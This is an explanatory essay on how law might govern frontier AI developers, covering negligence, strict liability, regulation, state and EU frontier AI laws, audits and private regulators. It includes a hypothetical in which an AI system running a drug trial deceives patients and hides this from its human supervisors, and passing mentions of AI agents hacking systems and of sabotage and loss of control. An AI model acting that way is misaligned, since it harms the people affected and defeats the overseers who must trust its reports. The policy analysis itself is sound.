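*Carroll Towing* gives a way to work out how much care is reasonable. In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and the harbourmaster adjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a pier in Manhattan. Soon afterwards six barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether its owner had also been careless by leaving it unattended.

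The Second Circuit held that this depended on three things: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

The judges applied the formula without figures. They noted that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and decided that in the rush of wartime the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

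To apply the formula to a model, suppose that criminals could use it to attack hospital computers, and that there is a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that does $500 million of harm. A monitor would reduce this chance to 0.5 percent. It would cost $4 million a year, including the cost of wrongly interrupting legitimate users. The relevant probability is the reduction that the monitor achieves, which is 1.5 percentage points:

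0.015 × $500 million = $7.5 million

The monitor prevents more expected harm than it costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the developer would bear only $100 million of the loss, and nobody could sue for the rest, the monitor would save it just $1.5 million a year and it would probably leave the monitor out. Liability for the whole $500 million would give it a financial reason to install the monitor.

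If a second monitor cost another $4 million and cut the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, it would prevent only $2 million of expected harm, so the developer could omit it without being negligent. The formula makes some allowance for false alarms because their cost is part of *B*. But its results are only as accurate as the estimates used. If the first monitor actually reduced the risk by 0.7 percentage points, it would prevent $3.5 million of expected harm, and the developer would be right to leave it out.

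Even with the first monitor in place, expected harm of $2.5 million a year remains, and under negligence the victims bear it. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that in a simple model both rules lead a firm to take the right amount of care. But only under strict liability does the firm have to count the remaining $2.5 million when it decides whether to carry out the activity and on what scale. Courts also have less to decide under strict liability, because they have to establish that the firm caused the harm but not how careful it should have been. When courts misjudge care under a negligence rule, firms may take too much of it to avoid being wrongly found liable.

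### Liability or regulation

Liability makes a firm pay for harm it has caused, while safety regulation sets rules it must follow beforehand. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. For a frontier developer, some of these favor liability and others favor regulation.

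Developers usually know more about their own models than officials do. This is mostly a reason to prefer liability, under which a firm chooses its own precautions and pays for any harm it causes. However, an agency that tested every developer's models could make comparisons that no single company can.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a catastrophe would cause more harm than the developer could pay for. Shavell (1986) analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could buy a $200 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But the developer cannot lose more than $50 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million, and the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough to justify buying it.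 This problem does not arise for ordinary injuries, because a large developer can easily compensate one family.

A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. A family with a relative's chat history knows which company to sue, but a hospital may never learn which model its attacker used. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that lawsuits are unlikely to deal with misinformation or election interference, and that a foreign developer may have no assets in the country where it does harm. Shavell describes a standard correction: divide damages by the probability that the firm is held liable. If victims succeed in one case out of four, courts should award four times the harm, but they would have to know the success rate. Lawsuits also do little about some false alarms, since hardly anyone can sue a developer for not releasing a model.

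Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, though perhaps only slightly. A regulator has to inspect all the time, whereas a court examines a firm's conduct only if harm occurs. Shavell (2012) argues that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce, and that courts should therefore look at each case in more detail than regulators do. But he also cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. And because so few companies build frontier models, inspecting them all would not take a large agency.

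Shavell concluded in the 1983 paper that liability is suited to the risks behind typical lawsuits, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. A frontier developer creates both kinds of risk. The companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither tool is necessarily better and that society generally does best by using both. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak when firms can avoid paying.

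### Liability as the main instrument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main tool for governing AI, because developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A government can tax pollution because it can measure how much each factory emits, but no one can yet measure how much risk each decision at an AI company creates. The resulting harms should often be traceable to a particular system, so Weil would make the developer pay when they occur.

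Weil favours strict liability because negligence would require developers to take only established precautions, and no one knows which precautions would make an arbitrarily capable model safe. A developer that had to pay for every harm would have a reason to invent better precautions.

For catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) after near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives patients to recruit them and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer would pay that $2 billion in punitive damages, $20 million to each patient.

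This amount is correct only if a lawsuit is certain to follow. If one in ten equally risky deployments led to a near miss, developers would expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion risk, and under Shavell's rule the damages should be ten times higher. Weil concedes that the scheme fails if catastrophes happen without earlier near misses. He also acknowledges that American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual loss; the multiple in his example is 200. He thinks state courts could change these rules, but prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules in advance.

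Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough to cover, or raised the money to insure itself. The insurer, an outside party with its own money at stake, would in effect decide whether the model could be released. How well this worked would depend on the details of the mandate. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) suggests that a mandate should concentrate on catastrophic risks, encourage a specialised insurer, and exclude insurers owned by the developers they cover. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that the usual case for strict liability looks stronger than it is because it leaves out the costs of insurance.

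In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill that would apply strict liability to frontier developers. Injured people could sue individually or as a group for up to six years after discovering the injury. A company could not use its terms of service to force them into private arbitration.

### Standards set by government

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a government standard in place before any harm occurs. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but Americans for Responsible Innovation says that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate for the risk. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them. It is also unhappy with officials who act without a standard. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted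 Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which the group describes as licensing in all but name. It argues that any federal law should meet six conditions:

- developers do not set safety standards alone
- the standards are mandatory, and a government authority sets and enforces them
- frontier models undergo testing before and after release, with public results
- a clear procedure exists for restricting or pausing a dangerous model
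- someone independent checks that developers meet the standards, starting with the government itself
- federal law displaces state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions

Americans for Responsible Innovation's full proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), followed in August. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but the frameworks would have to meet minimum federal standards. The regulator would update the standards periodically and could never reduce the margin of safety they provide. If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of every developer, which is close to Hand's reasoning about radios. Senior officials could immediately halt a model that posed a danger the standards had not anticipated. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and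 the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Complying with the federal standards would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework itself. Developers would pay these firms through a fund that the regulator runs, and no firm could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from any one developer.

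Some of the examiners would work inside the company, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest American banks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* (2026) describes this arrangement at a fictional developer, Unicorn AI. A resident team of ten to twelve people sees the company's test results, threshold assessments, and records of who raised which concerns with whom. They have no say over its research or products. But because they are there every day, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks starts taking two, and they can ask why.

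In an invented example, a developer called Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and a separate government team has 30 days to test it. Using its own tools on a version without safeguards, the team finds that the model has crossed a cyber threshold that Unicorn's tests had indicated it fell just short of. Unicorn then has seven days to submit a plan, and it stops internal use in the meantime because its own framework requires it. The example shows which powers outside testers would need to catch such errors, but it is not evidence that they would catch them.

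The rule that safety margins can never fall stops a company from weakening a standard to suit a launch. But it would also stop the regulator from lowering a margin it had set too cautiously, even if most of the resulting alarms were false. The proposal partly addresses this with a sunset clause that ends the whole system after nine years unless Congress renews it.

### Whether outsiders know enough

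The main objection to external rules and courts is that outsiders know too little about the technology. Weil makes this objection about regulators and expects some of their rules to be too strict and others too lax.

Supporters of external law reply that legislators can reduce this ignorance. They can require developers to report incidents, open their records to examiners and give outside testers access to their models, and they can protect employees who disclose violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the government to be able to hire experts on special terms, for example under a national laboratory's pay rules. In court, the parties bring their own experts. Weil adds that a jury can consider how a system failed, which is evidence of its risk that earlier decision-makers did not have. However, jurors could show hindsight bias by concluding that a harm was obvious merely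 because it happened.

Some legal rules also need less expertise than others. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over strict liability, partly because negligence takes more account of a model's benefits to other people. But Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

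A more serious weakness of compulsory disclosure is that it can reveal only what a company has found out. An engineer's memo about a suspected danger may become the best evidence against the company, while a competitor that never investigated has no such memo to disclose. Ramakrishnan therefore expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Strict liability might reduce the problem, since ignorance would be no defence, but he doubts that any change to liability rules would solve it. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate. The reply to the main objection thus depends on whether governments can recruit people able to do this work and whether courts can use the evidence well. Both questions can be tested only against the record of courts and regulators.

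## The case for laws that work through internal governance

A third position is that developers should make safety decisions themselves, while the law controls how they make them. A statute can require a company to write a safety framework, list the subjects it must cover, set penalties for breaking it, and require an independent check of compliance. Supporters hope to combine the developer's knowledge of its models with oversight by people who don't profit from their release. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all taken this approach in their frontier AI rules.

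### Regulating how a company plans

This approach is called management-based regulation. The law requires a firm to plan, document and follow its own risk controls instead of prescribing them. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and the political scientist David Lazer developed the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They sort regulations by the stage of a firm's work at which each applies. A rule requiring a particular filter on a chimney applies when the firm acts, and a limit on the smoke leaving the chimney applies to the result. Management-based regulation applies earlier, while the firm is planning. American meat and seafood processors, for example, must identify the steps at which contamination could enter their products, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records for inspectors to read.

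Coglianese and Lazer expect the approach to work best where firms differ too much for one precaution to suit them all, and where the regulator cannot easily measure the harm each firm causes. If firms were alike, the regulator could find the best precaution and require it. If harm were easy to measure, it could set a limit and let each firm choose how to meet it. Frontier developers clearly fit the condition about measurement, because severe harms happen too rarely to measure. They fit the condition about variety less well. The few companies that build frontier models work in similar ways, but the models change so fast that a precaution chosen this year may be useless next year. Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum rely on this point in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changeable for fixed barriers, and that regulation should resemble a leash,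 which lets a dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds it.

Overseeing internal governance is difficult because a regulator that cannot measure a firm's results will also struggle to judge whether a long plan is a good one. The law's success therefore depends largely on whether the firm wants to plan well. A meat processor loses customers when its products make them ill, so its interests overlap considerably with the public's. The overlap is smaller for an AI developer whose model might help a criminal attack people who are not the developer's customers.

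Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stricter version, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each firm writes rules for its own circumstances, and the regulator either approves them or sends them back. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, while the regulator checks that those staff are independent and competent. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the head of compliance must tell the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite expected this to suit large firms, which can afford a compliance department with some independence. They expected it to work only where the regulator could escalate from persuasion to fines to taking away the firm's licence. They also wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, so that the regulator and the firm could not make private deals.

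Under such a duty, the head of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have to tell a regulator whenever the chief executive released a model against the group's advice. The American statutes don't impose this duty or require advance approval of a company's rules.

### What the current laws require

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (reproduced by Public.Law), requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. The subjects include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards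 the developer applies, how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, its use of outside assessors, and its internal governance.

The company decides where each threshold lies and how strong each safeguard must be. But it must write, implement and comply with its framework, so it can break the law by ignoring one of its own thresholds. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another schedule it proposes, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or compliance, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

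*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own controls because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

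California has done less about verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company is following its framework. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and suspicion. *Trust but Verify*, which is much more favorable to the law, also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

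New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same language about frameworks and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive companies' reports and can issue regulations. California's government has no equivalent power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 relies on recommendations to the legislature to keep its definitions current. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

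Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the terms. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must describe each material deviation from the Act, give the developer's reasons, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within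 30 days of receiving it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice and following its chapter on safety and security. A company may decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show compliance another way. The Code's substantive requirements are stricter than those of the American laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes a measure requiring signatories to apply safeguards throughout a model's life to keep systemic risks "acceptable". Signatories still define much of what counts as acceptable, but EU officials can dispute the definition.

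| Law | What the developer must write | Must it follow its own framework? | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Yes | No routine check; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Yes | New state office receives reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
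| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Yes | Independent auditor every year; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework; fuller report on each model for the EU's AI Office | Yes, for signatories | AI Office, with outside evaluators for many models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

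All three state laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot user's plan to shoot five people falls well below that threshold, so the laws govern release decisions much more than referral decisions.

### How much the duties deter

The stronger provisions met opposition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington research institute, traces proposals for mandatory outside assessments through several legislatures. New York's original bill required them, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. A California State Assembly analysis lists other late changes to SB 53, including one that cut the maximum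 penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to cover only those that cause harm. An AI agent can break into a computer system without injuring anyone, and Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the penalty matters. Let *g* be what a company gains by breaking its framework, *q* the probability that the authorities discover and prove the violation, and *f* the fine. The fine alone deters the company only if

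*q* × *f* > *g*

Suppose a test required by the framework would delay a launch by two weeks and cost the company $10 million. A first fine of $1 million would not deter the company from skipping the test, even if the authorities were certain to find out. An annual audit that raised *q* from 20 to 90 percent would raise the expected fine from $200,000 to $900,000, still far too little to deter it. Under the EU's rules, a company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, so a detection probability of just under 1 percent would be enough, although regulators seldom impose the maximum.

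American law may deter more than these figures suggest. A proven violation could embarrass a company before its customers and investors, and a plaintiff could cite it as evidence of negligence. A company may also want to obey the law whatever the fine. Still, the fines themselves add little deterrence. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher contrasts SB 53's $1 million maximum with Anthropic's revenue, then almost $20 billion a year, or roughly $1 million every half hour.

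### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

Officials can also influence a company's internal governance without an AI statute. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it on conditions published in a Delaware statement of no objection and a California memorandum of understanding.

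Under the conditions, the Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the company's safety information. When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance.

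These conditions are more specific than SB 53 about who holds power. A developer satisfies SB 53 by describing its internal governance, even if the committee it describes can only advise. The attorneys general secured a committee with veto power but did not specify when it should use that power, and the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for nearly everything it knows about a model. The conditions therefore reduce the influence of profit on the final decision but do little to improve the evidence used to make it.

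### Obeying one's own rules

American administrative law has long required public agencies to follow the rules they make for themselves. The principle is named after *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 US Supreme Court case. Joseph Accardi had asked the government to suspend his deportation. The attorney general's own regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own judgment in deciding such requests. Accardi alleged that his name was on a list of "unsavory characters" to deport, which the attorney general had circulated before the board ruled, and that the board had simply obeyed. The Court held that while the regulations remained in force, the attorney general could not sidestep the board or dictate its decision. It gave Accardi a chance to prove his allegation, but the trial judge found that the board's members had made up their own minds, and in 1955 the Court let that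 finding stand.

The attorney general could change the regulations and keep such decisions for himself, but until he did, he had to respect the board. SB 53 and its successors apply a similar idea to private companies. A developer chooses its own thresholds and review procedure, and must then keep to them.

The analogy is weaker for enforcement. Accardi went to court himself, but only the state can enforce the New York and Illinois acts, so people harmed by a developer's breach can't sue under them. A company can also change its rules more easily than an agency can. An agency must usually publish a proposal and consider public comments before it amends a regulation, while a developer in California can weaken its framework first and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later.

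A developer can also reserve powers that the attorney general had given away. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group. If the chief executive told the group what to conclude, the case would clearly resemble Accardi's, but a chief executive who decided without the group would be following the company's own rules. A duty to obey a framework therefore limits a developer only as much as the framework's terms do.

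### Anthropic's two documents

Metzger and Stack found that American agencies wrote vaguer internal rules once courts began to enforce them. Anthropic is the clearest test of whether AI developers will do the same. It has published a *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) since 2023, and early versions committed the company to put particular safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a given level of capability. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did, and gave the RSP as its example.

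Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy on what best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

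Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP. She says it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic is legally bound only to vague commitments and not to its detailed ones. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the RSP, which dropped the central commitment to pause. Gallagher expects other developers to copy the arrangement because Anthropic, which has the best reputation for safety, has shown them how to do it.

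Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for keeping the two apart. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it focuses on the most central measures against catastrophe, and that separate documents cover legal requirements that exceed or differ from it. A company that could be fined over anything in its voluntary policy might publish fewer of its best ideas, so separating the documents may keep that policy ambitious. The public record cannot settle whether Anthropic intended this, but the effect matters more here than the intention. California can enforce the looser document but cannot enforce the stricter one as a framework, as one would expect from Metzger and Stack's finding.

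The separation probably made less difference to the pause commitment than Gallagher's criticism implies. If the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework in February 2026, SB 53 would still have let the company drop the commitment, as long as it published the change and a justification. Anthropic had praised the law for preventing companies from abandoning commitments "quietly", and it announced this change openly. The law would have mattered if Anthropic had broken the commitment while it was still in the policy.

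Very strict commitments can also make safety assessments less accurate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous delay while competitors went on building. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had reached any unreasonable conclusion as a result. But a rule that attaches severe consequences to a factual finding gives the people making it a motive to get it wrong, and making the rule legally binding could strengthen that motive. A looser rule may produce a more honest assessment of the model, but it also leaves the company freer to ignore that assessment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments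 the company would not follow. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI also has two documents, but the difference between them is less one-sided. Its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, presumably because the company took its definition of a catastrophe from the statutes. OpenAI could not narrow that definition because legislators had fixed it, which suggests that they can prevent some thinning by writing a minimum into the law. The statutes do not specify any safeguards, and Anthropic's compliance framework is thin on safeguards.

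Vague wording is a problem in voluntary documents too. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its *Preparedness Framework* by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the company replied that the relevant wording was ambiguous.

### Symbolic compliance

The most serious objection to this approach is that it can produce symbolic compliance, meaning structures that look like obedience to the law but do not change what the organisation does. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this objection while studying how employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not say in much detail what employers had to do. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman argued in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) that such structures spread partly because they looked like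 compliance, whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted.

Her later work, collected in *Working Law* (2016), extended this account to the courts. Personnel managers and employment lawyers recommended the new structures as the way to comply. As the structures became normal, judges started to treat them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking how well they worked. Edelman and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew over time. She called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law was supposed to control had ended up supplying its content.

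Frontier AI law shows some signs of the same process. Companies wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then made them compulsory. CSIS observes that the most burdensome proposals in the American states failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which the industry itself largely defines. Learned Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard in *The T.J. Hooper*, where he held that a whole trade could be careless.

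A company could satisfy much of this law and still make bad decisions. It might appoint a chief safety officer, convene a committee, record the committee's approval of every model and publish a long framework. If the committee never delayed a release, an outsider reading the documents could not easily tell whether every model had been safe or nobody had checked carefully. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern about a model passes through thresholds, evaluations, safeguard design, internal review and selective disclosure before the public reads about it, and a company can complete every one of these stages on paper.

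Federal legislation could make matters worse if it replaced state law with procedures with little content. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal from OpenAI and found that the company had described the displacement of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. In its own federal proposal, by contrast, Anthropic said Congress should displace state law only by enacting a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic recommends.

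Edelman accepted that such structures can be useful, because even an office created for show can acquire staff who believe in its purpose and use it to change the organisation. AI developers also differ from the employers she studied in that many of their safety staff joined because they feared the technology. But her work suggests that the outcome depends on whether anyone outside the company examines the decisions these structures produce, and not only the structures themselves.

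### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts audit AI companies with deep access to confidential information. Auditors would read governance records, interview staff, and examine models and training processes. They would check a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would choose their own measures of success instead of adopting the company's. Because a change to a model can make an audit out of date within days, a finding would lapse automatically when its assumptions stopped being true.

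The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a company determined to mislead its auditors might currently succeed.

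An auditor that depends on the developer for its income has a reason to be lenient, and evidence from other industries shows that this can distort audit results. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the financial auditors of American public companies. They warn that auditing could still become "a checkbox exercise".

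Gallagher thinks audits are necessary but not sufficient. She writes that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow. Illinois's audit has the same weakness. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, and a developer with an undemanding framework can comply while making poor decisions. The assessment of internal controls is more promising, because an auditor examining whether the head of safety has real authority might ask how often executives overruled that person.

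California has begun by regulating auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state, originally by 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organizations". A California State Assembly analysis calls them "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum, which a pure compliance audit does not assess. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or a verification organization. Nine days after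 signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies.

### Licensed private regulators

Audits need a standard, and the developer is a poor choice to write it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest giving that job to licensed private regulators instead of developers or civil servants. Under their plan for regulatory markets, the government decides what outcomes it wants, and the regulators compete to develop the technical methods for achieving them. Each developer must buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if it does the job badly. Gallagher compares this to financial reporting in the United States, where a private body writes the accounting standards and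 the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

Competition could produce better tests, because a regulator that found dangers at lower cost would win business. It could also reward leniency, since the developers choose whom to hire. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by watching outcomes. But the outcomes that matter most are rare catastrophes, and a lax regulator could operate for years without one. The government would need another way to judge regulators, perhaps by testing a sample of approved models itself, and would then need much of the expertise the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

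Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and supervise private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, giving companies a reason to join. Ball would rather have technologists than government officials write technical standards, and he has defended SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules for similar reasons.

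However, the protection removes one of the main reasons to take care. In the earlier example, a monitor that cost $4 million a year prevented $7.5 million of expected harm from criminals who attacked hospitals. A developer liable for all that harm would install the monitor. A developer with complete protection would save nothing by installing it, and would do so only if the certifier insisted, so victims would bear the harm if the certifier misjudged. California's SB 813 offers more limited protection. According to Mondaq, an audit can help reduce a company's liability, which leaves more of the incentive in place than immunity would.

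### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most frontier AI laws apply once a company has trained a model with a certain amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this is the wrong trigger. OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, in September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. These models gave better answers by spending longer on each question. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly used less computing power than the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

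Computing power is also hard to define. A company might use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run, or have an AI system design a more efficient successor. Legislators would have to decide which of these operations count, and developers could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. The state laws partly follow this approach, since their heaviest duties depend on revenue as well as computing power.

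The choice of trigger affects what a regulator can examine. A law about models focuses on a particular model when it is released. A law about the company can also cover how it guards secret algorithms, whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems, and what it does with models it never releases. Many of the failures that symbolic compliance conceals are of this kind, because they lie in an organisation's habits and do not appear in any one model's test results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation for a similar reason.

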